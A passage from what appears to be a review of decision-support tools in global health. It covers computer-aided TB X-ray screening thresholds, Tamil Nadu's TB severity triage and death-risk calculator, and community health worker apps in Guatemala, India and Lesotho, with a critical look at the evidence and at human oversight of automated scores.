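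A single threshold also performs differently across groups within a population. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues review, sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it, so the software missed nearly twice as large a share of cases in the second group. Scars from earlier tuberculosis cause false positives. In a South African comparison of 12 products, one product had a specificity of 87% in people who had never had the disease and 37% in people who had. Separate thresholds could reduce these differences, but thresholds specific to age and sex raised sensitivity by only 1.9 percentage points in a Ugandan dataset, and each extra threshold has to be maintained.

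### Who acts on the score

In South Africa, senior nurses ran the door-to-door TB TRIAGE+ visits. The software and the threshold determined who needed a sputum test, but the teams could also refer anyone they suspected of having tuberculosis. Neither Reither and colleagues nor Harkare and colleagues describe how the teams learned to use CAD.

In the Manila project, an MSF radiologist and a radiographer trained at the manufacturer's headquarters in the Netherlands, then spent three weeks in Tondo teaching radiographers, radiologists and clinicians on the job. Local physicians had a one-day orientation. Over the following year the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

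Staff in Tondo had reservations about relying on the score alone. One rated their confidence in it at 70 out of 100, because some X-rays that the software passed as negative clearly showed something. Another was glad that a radiologist could overrule a low score and refer the patient anyway. A third wanted the power to have people with low scores tested, but conceded that this would use up resources. Staff at first resisted raising the threshold, but accepted it once they saw how few people near the cut-off tested positive. They therefore helped to oversee the threshold as well as individual cases, which is unusual. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), an interview study from the same project, reports that the new division of work was hard at first and that staff needed training and technical support to manage it.

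TB TRIAGE+ also tested whether a second automatic filter could save money. The alternative procedure gave people with middling scores a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and only those with a raised result went on to Xpert. The trial applied both procedures to every participant. Of 73 cases, CAD alone found 69, and CAD with the blood test found 60. Adding the blood test also cost 37% more per case, because the tests and the staff to run them cost more than the Xpert tests they saved.

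### From a high score to treatment

A high score is useful only if the person completes the sputum test, and in TB TRIAGE+ nearly everyone did. Under one procedure or the other, 5,405 people needed an Xpert test, and only 114 had no result. Of these, 46 could not cough up any sputum and 49 refused or withdrew. In March 2026, WHO (2026) backed tests that use a tongue swab, which may help people who cannot produce sputum. Of the 78 people the teams diagnosed at the visit, 70 were on treatment eight weeks after screening.

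A trial whose staff visit homes and follow people up should do well on this measure, but routine programmes can come close. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports on a government programme in Delhi's slums that X-rayed 168,568 people in nine months, at schools, community halls and other sites. The software flagged 18,377 of them, and 91.7% completed the follow-up test, which confirmed tuberculosis in 877. If the other 1,511 had the disease at the same rate, the programme missed about 79 cases that the software had flagged.

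Far more people drop out before the X-ray, and no choice of threshold can make up for their absence. In TB TRIAGE+, 36% of the adults in the households were absent when the teams visited. Just over half of the absent adults were men, compared with 38% of those screened, and men are more likely to have tuberculosis.

The confirmatory test can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people who live with tuberculosis patients in which a single routine Xpert test found only 7 of 23 cases. More than 30% of those who had a high CAD score and a negative first test later turned out to have the disease. A nurse who treats a negative Xpert result as final despite a very abnormal X-ray may therefore send home someone who needs another test.

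### Findings that nobody reads

A radiologist checking an X-ray for tuberculosis may also notice an enlarged heart or a tumour. WHO listed CAD's inability to detect other lung disease as a drawback when it made its recommendation, and it had no data on how well the software could tell one condition from another. Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern about common abnormalities other than tuberculosis in *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*. A low score means only that the X-ray does not look much like tuberculosis, but a patient who hears "your X-ray was negative" may well think their lungs are healthy.

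Letting staff refer people on their own suspicion could recover some of these findings, but it needs proper follow-up. The TB TRIAGE+ teams recorded 102 people with suspicious symptoms or X-rays and no positive test. None of the 86 people they reached eight weeks later had started tuberculosis treatment. The suspicions may have been mostly wrong, since a study doctor often revised them, or the health facilities may not have pursued them. The trial's records of these referrals are too incomplete to tell which.

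### Whether to remove the reader

The best argument for replacing the reader with software is that most of these places have no reader. In a Lesotho village, the realistic alternative to computer-aided detection (CAD) is asking people about symptoms such as cough and fever, but 46 of the 100 people with confirmed tuberculosis in TB TRIAGE+ had none of the four main symptoms. A CAD reading cost $0.80. Giving everyone an Xpert test instead would have found more cases, but at an estimated $6,961 per case, compared with $5,454 for CAD. Expert readers also miss cases. Chen and colleagues report that experts in rural South Africa had judged the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis to be normal.

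The case against replacing the X-ray reader with software depends less on accuracy than on whether anyone would notice a mistake. A badly chosen threshold misses the same kinds of patient at every site that uses it, whereas a poor radiologist misses some of the patients in one clinic. If a programme tests only people with high scores, its own data will not show whom the threshold missed. Where a radiologist is available, even remotely, Manila's arrangement seems better than full replacement. There, the software refers people by default, and the radiologist can add patients it passed over.

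Where there is no radiologist, the obvious safeguard is to test a random sample of people who score below the threshold. This is expensive when the disease is rare. If one low scorer in 1,000 has tuberculosis, 3,000 tests would find about three cases and cost about $31,500, or 8% of what TB TRIAGE+ spent on screening with CAD alone. A single village project could hardly afford this, but a national programme could do it once for each machine and software version and give every site a checked threshold.

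## Tamil Nadu: five bedside measurements that send a tuberculosis patient to hospital

Most people with tuberculosis take their medicine at home, but some are so ill at diagnosis that they may die within weeks without hospital care. In April 2022 the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu began checking every newly diagnosed adult for this risk, at about 2,500 public health facilities in 30 districts outside the capital, Chennai. The programme, Tamil Nadu Kasanoi Erappila Thittam (TN-KET, Tamil for "TB death-free project"), started with a fixed rule on a paper form. A statistical model that predicts each patient's chance of death followed in 2025.

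### The rule and its origins

Frederick, Ganapathy and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained reduction in program-reported TB death rate in six districts*, give the cut-offs. A patient is "triage-positive" if at least one of these is true:

- body mass index (BMI) of 14 or less
- BMI of 16 or less, with swollen feet or ankles
- more than 24 breaths a minute
- oxygen saturation below 94%
- unable to stand without support

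The first two criteria each indicate very severe undernutrition, the next two each indicate respiratory insufficiency, and the last indicates poor physical condition. A person 165 cm tall with a BMI of 14 weighs 38 kg. The rule excludes children under 15 and people with known drug-resistant tuberculosis because specialists assess both groups anyway.

In 2021, India's national guidelines already recommended a severity check for every patient, but the check used 16 indicators, including blood tests and a chest X-ray. Many clinics can't do these tests, and *Eleven tips for operational researchers working with health programmes* warns that sending every patient elsewhere for them could cause delay. In neighbouring Karnataka, half of the deaths within two months happened in the first two weeks. Patients there with any of the three conditions were 2.4 times as likely to die in those two months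 as patients with none.

Karnataka and Gujarat tried the short list of measurements before Tamil Nadu did. *Triaging for Severe Illness amongst Adults with Tuberculosis* (Shewade, Frederick and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff found 35% of patients triage-positive in Karnataka and 42% in Gujarat, but had no system for referring them. The pilots could show that ordinary clinics were able to identify very ill patients, but not whether this helped the patients. Tamil Nadu added a referral system with ambulance transport and hospital beds.

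### From the clinic to the ward

The programme relies on existing staff. A health worker at the diagnosing facility takes the measurements and fills in the form, with help from a laboratory technician and a tuberculosis health visitor if the facility has them. A medical officer reviews the form. Asha Frederick, the state's tuberculosis officer, says in Science Chronicle's *Differentiated TB Care* that the programme also trained supervisors who are not nurses to take the measurements at primary health centres.

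Training took place between December 2021 and February 2022. Trainers stressed that the facility that diagnoses a patient should do the triage, rather than leave it to the facility that later provides treatment. Shewade and colleagues do not report how many hours the training took. For supervision, a senior treatment supervisor copies each form into the Severe TB Web Application (TB SeWA). Once a week, a district coordinator looks for patients who have dropped out between steps and tells staff what to correct.

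The health worker can refer patients but can't admit them. A public ambulance takes triage-positive patients to one of about 150 hospitals, which together have set aside 900 beds. A physician there makes the full assessment and decides whether to admit the patient. Hemant Shewade, the government epidemiologist who leads the programme with Frederick, told Science Chronicle that doctors were reluctant at first because they were used to sending tuberculosis patients to specialised hospitals.

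Shewade and colleagues counted patients at each step of a two-week pilot in March 2022. *The First Differentiated TB Care Model From India* did the same for the programme's first three months, and *Delhi-Triage and Treat Tuberculosis Initiative* summarises those three-month counts. Each percentage below is a share of the row above it.

| Step | Pilot, 14–27 March 2022 | April–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
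| Adults diagnosed | 2,382 | 14,961 |
| Triaged | 1,636 (69%) | 11,599 (78%) |
| Triage-positive | 290 (18%) | 1,509 (13%) |
| Fully assessed at a hospital | 160 (55%) | 1,128 (75%) |
| Confirmed severely ill | 136 (85%) | 993 (88%) |
| Admitted | 116 (85%) | 909 (92%) |
| Died in hospital | 4 (3%) | about 36 (4%) |

In the pilot, 130 of the 290 triage-positive patients never had the full assessment. A statewide lack of beds is very unlikely to explain this, because Shewade and colleagues estimated that the programme would need about 5,390 bed-days a month, and 900 beds supply 27,000. Science Chronicle reported that by December 2022, 88% of the patients who should have been referred, assessed and confirmed had completed all three steps.

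Hospitals made 92% of the diagnoses in the pilot, and 59% of the patients admitted under the programme were already inpatients when staff triaged them. For these patients, a positive triage result was a reason to keep them in hospital. Shewade and colleagues had heard that hospitals used to discharge people as soon as they diagnosed tuberculosis. Even so, the median stay in the pilot was four days, against a target of seven.

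In late 2022, hospitals had recorded a total severity score for only 39% of the severely ill patients referred after triage, according to *Quality of comprehensive assessment among severely ill TB patients referred after triaging* (Shewade, Frederick and colleagues, 2024). The missing scores make it harder to know how carefully the physicians were checking the clinics' work.

### Patients the triage missed

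The triage criteria are a subset of the hospital's own, so the hospital should confirm severe illness in nearly everyone the clinic refers. The 15% it did not confirm in the pilot probably reflect measurement errors. When triage misses a severely ill patient, the patient goes home with pills, and nobody routinely checks for the error. Patients who score below the threshold in X-ray screening are not routinely checked either.

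*Role of triage audit in an ongoing differentiated TB care initiative*, by Jeyakumar, Kalaiselvi and colleagues (2025), looked for these patients in 11 districts that had missed the programme's goal of 30% fewer deaths. Staff there had entered 55,441 people in TB SeWA, 113% of the 48,905 adults diagnosed, but the application also accepted patients from outside the programme, such as those of private doctors. When the investigators matched individual records, they found only 41,194 of the 48,905, or 84%. Managers who relied on the totals could not see that thousands of patients had no triage record.

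The investigators then visited 158 patients at home and repeated every measurement except the breathing rate, which they thought inappropriate to count there. Only 98 of these patients had a record in TB SeWA. The table compares the two sets of results for those 98.

| | Recorded at diagnosis | Found at the home visit |
|---|---|---|
| BMI below 14 | 7 | 16 |
| Swollen feet or ankles | 2 | 13 |
| Oxygen saturation below 94% | 3 | 11 |
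| Unable to stand without support | 6 | 12 |
| Triage-positive | 27 | 35 |

The two assessments disagreed on far more patients than the totals of 27 and 35 suggest. Jeyakumar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.11 for triage status, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With those totals, that means only about 12 patients were positive both times. The clinics had classed the other 23 or so of the 35 as not severely ill.

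Some of the 23 may have got worse after diagnosis, since about half of the visits took place more than two weeks later. But only 35% of patients remembered anyone examining their legs, whereas 98% remembered the oxygen reading. There were signs of the same problem in the pilot, where staff recorded swelling in fewer than 2% of patients with a BMI between 14 and 16, the group for whom swelling decides the result. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that health workers may skip measurements when a patient looks well, and may avoid touching patients for fear of infection. They also suspect that new staff lack training.

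This casts some doubt on the low share of triage-positive patients in Tamil Nadu, which was 18% against 35% in Karnataka. Shewade and colleagues attribute the gap to better nutrition in Tamil Nadu. But the share of patients with a BMI below 16 differed much less, at 25% in Tamil Nadu and 30% in Karnataka, so missed findings may well account for part of the gap.

### A percentage beside a yes or no

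In mid-2025 the National Institute of Epidemiology, a government research institute in Chennai, added a model that predicts a patient's risk of death to TB SeWA. Until then the application had only labelled patients as severely ill or not. According to The Week's *Tamil Nadu first state to implement TB death prediction model*, it now also displays this risk, which ranges from 10% to 50% for severely ill patients and from 1% to 4% for everyone else.

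*Tuberculosis death prediction calculator for prospective use at diagnosis* (Shanmugasundaram, Shewade and colleagues, BMJ Open, 2026) describes the model, which the institute built from the records of 55,971 adults diagnosed at public facilities between July 2022 and June 2023. According to a summary of the paper by Omnicuris, a medical education site, 7.4% of the patients died within a year, and 68% of those deaths came in the first two months. The five triage measurements alone predicted death nearly as well as the many variables in the national tuberculosis register. The register's data also take about three weeks to become complete, which is too late for many of the patients who die early.

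The published calculator also uses age, sex, the site of the infection, earlier treatment and whether a laboratory confirmed the diagnosis. Its area under the curve is 0.754, so when it scores one patient who died and one who survived, it gives the higher risk to the one who died about 75% of the time. The calculator is useful for sorting a large group but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one patient.

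The percentage changes little for a health worker who has the form. The two ranges do not overlap, so the rule has already selected any patient with a high predicted risk. Officials intend to use the number mainly for persuasion. Shewade told The Week that the typical severely ill patient reaches a ward within a day, but about a quarter wait up to three to six days. He hopes a clear risk figure will move staff to act sooner. It might also help persuade a family that wants to go home to stay. But the figure could backfire, because "severely ill" leaves no room for argument, while a busy doctor may take "10%" to mean a 90% chance that the patient will be fine.

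The risk score may also come too late. In the pilot, staff filled in the paper form a median of one day after diagnosis but entered it in TB SeWA after six days. By then, most of the patients who would be admitted were already in a ward. Jeyakumar and colleagues heard that many districts still entered their forms at the end of the month. The model also can't correct a bad measurement. If a patient has a BMI of 15.5 and swollen ankles but nobody checks their legs, the form classifies them as "not severely ill" and the screen shows a reassuringly low percentage.

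A percentage seems more useful for triage-negative patients, whom the rule would send home. If 120 of 1,000 patients are triage-positive, the figures above imply that about 50 of the 1,000 die within two months. If the 880 triage-negative patients have an average risk of 2.5%, they account for 22 of those deaths, more than 40% of the total. The rule treats all 880 alike, but the calculator could pick out, for example, older people who have had tuberculosis before. Karur district already does something similar without the calculator. Frederick and colleagues report that its hospitals also admit elderly patients and those with poorly controlled diabetes, whatever their triage result.

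The predictions will also need updating. The institute fitted the model to patients from the programme's first full year, many of whom were admitted to hospital because of the rule, so a severely ill patient who stays at home probably has a higher risk of death than the screen shows. But reported death rates have fallen since that year, which would make the predictions too high for patients who do get a bed.

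### How much of the fall in deaths is due to the programme

Early deaths in Tamil Nadu fell from more than 600 in April 2022 to fewer than 350 in December, according to Science Chronicle. Frederick and colleagues write that since 2024 routine data have shown a 30% fall in the statewide death rate. In the six districts they describe in detail, the death rate fell over two years by between 22% in Kanniyakumari (from 10.4% to 8.1%) and 62% in Dharmapuri (from 12.6% to 4.8%).

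They chose those six because deaths had fallen there, so results from the six don't show how well the programme works in general. The statewide fall has no control group either, because all 30 districts started together and Frederick and colleagues do not compare them with Chennai. If the districts had started a few months apart in random order, the state would have had a fair test at little extra cost.

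The programme also began when deaths were unusually high after COVID-19. How far they would have fallen without it depends on the death rate before the pandemic, and the sources disagree about that rate. Frederick and colleagues say that it rose from 6% among patients diagnosed in 2019 to 7%. *Eleven tips for operational researchers working with health programmes* gives 3.4% for 2019 and 6.4% for 2020. Kumar (2026), in *एमपी में अब नहीं होगी टीबी से मौतें*, reports that Shewade now puts the rate at about 4%. That is a clear improvement on 6%, but if the 3.4% figure is right, Tamil Nadu has only returned to about its pre-pandemic rate.

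Jeyakumar and colleagues list death rates separately for districts that met the 30% goal and those that did not, which allows a further check.

| | April–December 2022 | 2023 | January–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 districts that met the goal: triage-positive | 10.1% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| 19 districts that met the goal: died | 6.1% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 11 districts that did not: triage-positive | 14.3% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
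| 11 districts that did not: died | 8.2% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The death rate does not seem to have fallen because more mild cases were diagnosed, which would lower the rate without saving anyone. Open Magazine's *India’s TB Mortality Fell 38%. How Far Is It From Ending TB?* (2026) reports that a national screening drive has found nearly 1.5 million people who had tuberculosis without symptoms. But the share of triage-positive patients across the 30 districts stayed at about 12% throughout, which suggests that patients were no less ill at diagnosis. The long-term national trend is also too slow to explain the fall. Tuberculosis deaths per million Indians have fallen by about 4% a year, according to the WHO estimates in Prokerala's *Tuberculosis deaths decline 38 pc in India since 2015* (2026).

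In the same table, however, the death rate fell by 51% between 2022 and 2023 in the districts that met the goal and by 48% in those that did not. The programme judges districts by quarterly groups of patients, which may explain why some missed a 30% goal despite this fall. If careful triage were the main cause, deaths should have fallen much less in the 11 districts where the audit found so much of the triage missing or wrong.

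The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. A drop from 7% to 4% is 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but in the example above only 28 early deaths per 1,000 occur among the triage-positive. Even allowing for some later deaths, hospitals would have had to save nearly all of these patients to produce the whole fall. TN-KET has probably prevented some deaths by getting starving and breathless people into hospital sooner, but recovery from the pandemic and generally better care probably account for much of the decline. Shewade and Frederick, who run the programme, also co-wrote most of the studies of it. An analysis that adjusts for differences between patients was still under review in May 2026.

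### Other states

In 2026 OC Academy, another medical education site, reported that the Central TB Division, which runs India's national programme, had not yet acted on the institute's recommendation to include the tool. The institute therefore planned to make the calculator freely available. In June it urged other states and countries to record the five measurements, according to The Tribune's *TB death prediction calculator developed for early hospitalisation of high-risk patients* (2026). Tuberculosis programmes elsewhere in India do not routinely collect these measurements, so staff there would lack the data the calculator needs.

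Kumar's article from late November 2026 describes a conference session in Gwalior, after which experts were to discuss with Madhya Pradesh's tuberculosis officer the possibility of adopting the Tamil Nadu model. The headline, however, says the state will adopt it.

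## Community workers who may only refer and those who may treat: Guatemala, India and Lesotho

A health worker in Tamil Nadu can send a very ill patient by ambulance to a reserved hospital bed. Lay workers in villages can often do less. After an alert, some can only phone for help or tell a family to see a doctor, while others can start treatment on the spot. Programmes in Guatemala, India and Lesotho cover this range.

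| | Guatemala (safe+natal) | India (SMARThealth) | Lesotho (ComBaCaL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay worker | Maya midwife | ASHA | CHW elected by the village |
| Condition | Complications of pregnancy and birth | Risk of heart attack and stroke | High blood pressure and diabetes |
| What the worker may do after an alert | Call a clinical team and refer | Refer to a doctor and follow up | Start, adjust and continue a few medicines, or refer |
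| Software | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and a risk score | Fixed rules and a risk score |

The programmes in India and Lesotho use a conventional risk score that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. None of the three programmes used machine learning in the studies described here, and none of their apps is a language model like those being tested with CHWs in Nigeria, Rwanda and Ethiopia.

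### A checklist that can only raise concern

About half of births in Guatemala's rural Maya communities take place at home with a midwife, who has usually learned by apprenticeship. Maya Health Alliance, a Guatemalan health organisation, developed the smartphone app safe+natal with midwives in Tecpán municipality. *mHealth intervention to improve the continuum of maternal and perinatal care* (Martinez, Coyote Ixen and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the app with 44 of these midwives. At least half had a year of schooling or less, and about one in five could read and write a simple sentence in Spanish. The app therefore relies on pictures and spoken instructions.

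The midwife first chooses the type of visit (pregnancy, birth or after birth), and the app shows her pictures of danger signs. If she taps a serious one, such as bleeding or a seizure, the phone interrupts the visit and calls a clinical team on duty at Maya Health Alliance. For a less urgent sign, such as fever in pregnancy, a screen at the end of the visit asks her to call. The phone also takes readings from a blood pressure cuff, a pulse oximeter and a small Doppler device that picks up the baby's heartbeat. It texts the team if any reading reaches one of these limits:

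- mother's heart rate of 60 or below, or 100 or above
- mother's oxygen saturation of 90% or below
- systolic blood pressure (the upper number) of 70 or below, or 140 or above
- diastolic blood pressure (the lower number) of 90 or above
- baby's heart rate of 120 or below, or 160 or above

The team helps the midwife judge how urgent the case is and arranges transport if the woman needs a hospital.

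In effect, the software can escalate a case, but only a person can downgrade it. If the midwife taps "severe headache", the team gets an alert even when the woman's blood pressure is normal, and a high reading alerts the team even if the midwife thinks the woman is well. Either one is enough, as in the arrangement described earlier for the nurse and the red screen.

The rule makes sense because a family loses money and a day or two on an unnecessary journey, whereas untreated pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) can kill the mother. The rule also removes one route to automation bias, since a worried midwife never sees advice to keep the woman at home. The other route remains, because a midwife who sees no alert may still relax and miss something the checklist does not cover.

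One-way escalation produces false alarms. A pregnancy visit involves 14 checks, nine for danger signs and five on readings. If each check gave a false alarm in 2% of healthy women, independently of the others, about 25% of healthy women would trigger at least one alert per visit. Some of the limits are also strict. A baby's heart rate of 115 triggers a text message, although the normal range is usually given as 110 to 160. One-way escalation is therefore workable only if a clinical team answers the phone and deals with these alerts.

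### The trial in Tecpán

In 2016 Martinez and colleagues randomly assigned 23 midwives to use the app and 21 to use a laminated card with the same danger signs and the emergency numbers. They kept midwives from the same settlement in the same group. After seven months, the card group switched to the app. Training took four days for the app and two for the card. Each midwife then had to handle three role-played cases and complete at least 90% of the 60 tasks on an observer's checklist. Six of the first 23 app users failed, then passed after two more days of training.

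In those seven months, the median referral rate was 33 per 100 births with the app and 20 with the card. The card group's rate rose to 34 after it switched to the app. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that adjusted for the season and for repeated measurements of the same midwives. The trial had 44 midwives, whose referral rates varied widely, so it was too small to show whether the app increased referrals.

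The trial also can't separate the effect of the app from that of the blood pressure cuff. Midwives in the area do not normally measure blood pressure, and they can't do so with only a card. The one clear difference in diagnoses was in disorders involving high blood pressure, which clinicians found in 15 women in the early group and 4 in the later group. Midwives with a cuff and a card showing a cutoff of 140 might have found many of the same women.

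### Navigators

More than 90% of the women referred in the trial reached a health facility, whichever tool was used. Most of the others stayed home because a relative refused permission, they were afraid of the hospital, or they did not see the problem as an emergency. Hospital staff rarely speak Mayan languages, and many Maya women expect mistreatment there.

Maya Health Alliance responded by hiring care navigators. *Obstetric care navigation* (Austad, Juarez and colleagues, 2019) describes them as Maya women trained in medical interpretation, labour support and calming conflicts. When the clinical team decides on an emergency referral, the navigator on call arranges the ambulance and goes with the woman. If the family refuses, she visits the home to find out why. The four public facilities in the area agreed to let navigators into every room, including operating theatres.

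Austad and colleagues report that the share of births with facility-level care rose from 24% to 62% in the first year. The 62% probably counts referrals rather than women. The programme completed 530 referrals for 847 births, or 63%, but navigators accompanied only 276 women, many of them more than once. Part of the increase also comes from a wider definition that includes the routine referrals the programme began to make, for example for women with diabetes. Emergency referrals alone still doubled, from a median of 13 a month to 27.5. Of the 782 mothers interviewed after birth, 64% had delivered at home.

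### Whether the referrals were needed

A higher referral rate is good only if the additional patients needed referral. In the trial, midwives made 223 referrals, and the treating clinicians recorded 164 complications of the types that Martinez and colleagues list. If no patient had more than one, about 74% of referrals led to one of these diagnoses, far higher than the positive predictive values of 17% and 39% in the example of the nurse. But more than half of the 164 were problems with the progress of labour, which a midwife can often see without an app.

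The clinical team seems to have filtered out few cases in the year before the navigators started, when it received a median of 14 calls a month and made 13 emergency referrals. Either the midwives called only about women who plainly needed a hospital, or the clinicians were reluctant to overrule them by phone. The following year, the monthly medians rose to 47 calls and 27.5 emergency referrals.

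The evidence on newborns is less reassuring. *Working with lay midwives to improve the detection of neonatal complications* (Juarez, Juarez and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to raise referrals in the first week of life. The midwives often skipped the baby's examination because the app placed it within the mother's visit and families paid them only for the mother's care. Referrals rose from 1.5% of births to 9.9% after the team gave the midwives a day's training, a separate newborn checklist, about $3 for each newborn examination and a picture-based screen for entering birth weight.

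The team had set a referral target of 10% because at least 10% of babies in the region have a low birth weight. That is a sensible guess at the need, but reaching the target does not show that midwives referred the right babies. Juarez and colleagues expected a good deal of over-referral. A doctor reviewed the records of every referral, and a nurse went through the results with each midwife and suggested a local health post for minor complaints. Midwives were paid for examining a baby, whatever the result, so they had no direct reason to refer healthy ones. The time between newborn deaths seemed to lengthen, but not by more than chance could explain.

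In a later report from the same organisation, *Integrating Indigenous Maya practices and digital health tools to improve outcomes*, Venzor Strader, Castro Aragón and colleagues (2025) write more bluntly that the earlier newborn work was unsustainable and did not significantly reduce deaths. Since July 2024, newborn technicians with three to four months of training have used a new app on home visits to babies. About 10% of babies now get a routine referral and 4% an emergency one, but families complete only 63% of the routine referrals and 77% of the emergency ones.

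These referrals, most of them for low birth weight, have overloaded local services. Nearly a quarter of the babies weigh under 2.5 kg, and the hanging scales that midwives use are not accurate enough. Some parents fear separation from the baby or discrimination at the hospital. The team has therefore lowered its weight threshold for referral and now helps families care for more small babies at home. This suggests that some earlier referrals were avoidable, although no study has compared referred babies with similar babies who stayed at home. Recorded deaths have not fallen since 2024. Venzor Strader and colleagues think this is largely because the programme now finds previously uncounted deaths.

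Maya Health Alliance is also adding machine learning to safe+natal to look for signs of pre-eclampsia and poor growth in recordings of the baby's heartbeat. One-way escalation will matter more then, because a midwife could dismiss a justified worry if the model returns "low risk", a risk that a checklist doesn't pose.

### India: a doctor's appointment without medicines

SMARThealth India had enough doctors who could prescribe. *Why do strategies to strengthen primary health care succeed in some places* (Schierhout, Praveen and colleagues, 2021) examines how it worked at 18 government health centres in rural Andhra Pradesh between 2014 and 2016. ASHAs used a tablet to measure people's cardiovascular risk at home. They referred people at high risk to the health centre's doctor, who also had decision support, and followed up with these patients afterwards. ASHAs could advise people about salt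 and exercise but could not prescribe.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all 18 centres began without the programme and a randomly chosen group switched to it every six months. The main outcome was the share of high-risk people with a systolic blood pressure below 140. Independent staff measured it in samples of high-risk people, whether or not an ASHA had seen them. Blood pressure control improved both before and after centres switched, and overall the programme had no detectable effect. Doctors' prescribing moved slightly closer to the guidelines.

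The ASHAs did most of what the programme asked of them.

| Step | People | Share of the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Screened by an ASHA | 53,387 | |
| At high risk | 8,449 | 100% |
| Followed up by an ASHA at least once | 7,171 | 85% |
| Saw the government doctor at least once | 5,801 | 69% |

The share who saw the government doctor ranged from 48% to 89% between centres, but it was a poor predictor of whether the programme worked. At one centre 89% went, but the programme had little or no effect on blood pressure. Some patients there thought the government's pills were too weak and bought others. At another centre only 55% went, yet every outcome in the trial improved. Patients there collected medicines from whichever source had them that month, including a charity and a mobile clinic, and ASHAs fetched pills for older people who could not travel. ASHAs in five of the 18 areas did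 this, although it was outside their official role.

Trust in the ASHAs also differed. At one centre the doctor came to the village whenever the ASHAs had gathered their high-risk patients. Another doctor thought graduates should replace the ASHAs. Where neither the health centre nor the mobile clinic openly backed them, ASHAs told villagers that the tablet sent its readings to a doctor in a distant town, who examined them and sent back a report. That helped people accept the screening, but it may also have led them to believe a doctor was checking every result.

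In one area where blood pressure control got worse, the programme had recruited many ASHAs who were new to the role. These ASHAs had little contact with the health centre, and when patients asked what difference a visit would make, the ASHAs talked about salt and vegetables. Schierhout and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the variation. They chose some of these centres for close study because their results were extreme, so the local explanations are plausible but unproven.

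The null result is somewhat uncertain. Blood pressure control rose sharply in 14 of the 18 areas during the trial's second step, which coincided with a severe heatwave, and hot weather tends to lower blood pressure. But the programme clearly did not produce the large improvement that one might expect from its screening figures. Many patients saw a doctor but came home without a month's supply of pills. Some ASHAs stopped referring people to centres where this happened, because the patients came back and blamed them.

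### Lesotho: medicines in the village

Lesotho's community health workers normally have six weeks of training and may screen and refer patients. In two trials in 103 mountain villages, half of the workers could also treat patients. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) covers high blood pressure, and *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* (Gerber, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) covers diabetes.

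All the CHWs had about a week of extra training for each disease, in screening and data collection. Those in the treatment villages had two more days of training in managing it. The app's fixed rules kept their authority narrow.

For high blood pressure, the CHW could offer a pill combining two common drugs, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, in a low or a high dose. The patient first needed raised readings on two different days, or two very high readings at least half an hour apart. The app recommended referral if the high dose failed, if the patient had side effects or alarming symptoms, or if the drugs might be unsafe. Pregnant women were not eligible.

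For diabetes, CHWs could start metformin at 500 mg a day and raise the dose weekly, up to 2,000 mg a day. The app prompted them to consult a professional first if the patient's blood sugar was very high or the patient already took insulin or several diabetes drugs. It recommended referral if blood sugar stayed high on the maximum dose. CHWs could also give a cholesterol-lowering statin to eligible patients with either disease.

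Nurses at the nearest health facility met the CHWs every month, answered questions and restocked their medicines. The research team monitored the data remotely through the app. CHWs in both groups of villages received about $20 a month for the study work, on top of the government's $40. It is not yet known whether a health ministry could afford this, and the team plans to study cost-effectiveness next (University of Basel, 2026).

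In the comparison villages, CHWs screened people in the same way and then referred them. The table shows the results after 12 months.

| | Blood pressure: CHWs treat | Blood pressure: CHWs refer | Diabetes: CHWs treat | Diabetes: CHWs refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 271 | 272 | 52 enrolled | 51 enrolled |
| Started treatment, of those untreated before | 88% | 37% | 81% | 41% |
| Main outcome | 58% below 140/90 | 48% below 140/90 | average HbA1c 6.5% | average HbA1c 7.1% |

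The blood pressure result is positive but modest. The adjusted odds of control were 1.52 times as high where CHWs could treat, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 2.29. About 77 more people started treatment than in the comparison villages, but only 26 more ended with controlled blood pressure. The CHWs who treated patients also took the final readings. The app averaged the last two of three readings, which limits bias, but it would have been better to have independent staff take them.

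HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. After adjustment, it was 0.46 percentage points lower where CHWs could treat, but the interval runs from 1.14 lower to 0.22 higher, which includes zero. The trial found fewer people with diabetes than expected and recruited fewer than half of the 240 people it needed. In this trial, study staff took the final measurement.

Neither trial found a safety problem, though both were too small to rule out rare harms. In the blood pressure trial, three people died in the villages where CHWs could treat and six in the villages where they could not. Nine patients had swollen ankles from amlodipine, but the swelling cleared up after a change of drug. After a year, 86% of the blood pressure patients in care in the treatment villages were still with their CHW. Of the 30 who went to a health facility instead, 15 did so because they preferred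 it.

Although community workers in the blood pressure trial's treatment villages could prescribe statins, only 28% of the people eligible for one were taking it after a year. Gerber and colleagues suspect problems with both the app and the supply of statins.

### When the app is wrong

These CHWs had less discretion than "independent prescribing" suggests. The app worked out the dose from a national guideline, and the CHW took the measurements, asked about side effects and handed over the pills. For oversight, it matters whether a CHW would notice a bad recommendation.

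*Feasibility study of a novel mHealth clinical decision support application* (Duffy, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) reports discouraging results from another part of Guatemala. It followed 32 people with high blood pressure for six months in San Lucas Tolimán. Six CHWs saw them monthly, using a fixed-rule app that could recommend three blood pressure drugs, and changed most medicines during the visit. A doctor reviewed the records after each visit.

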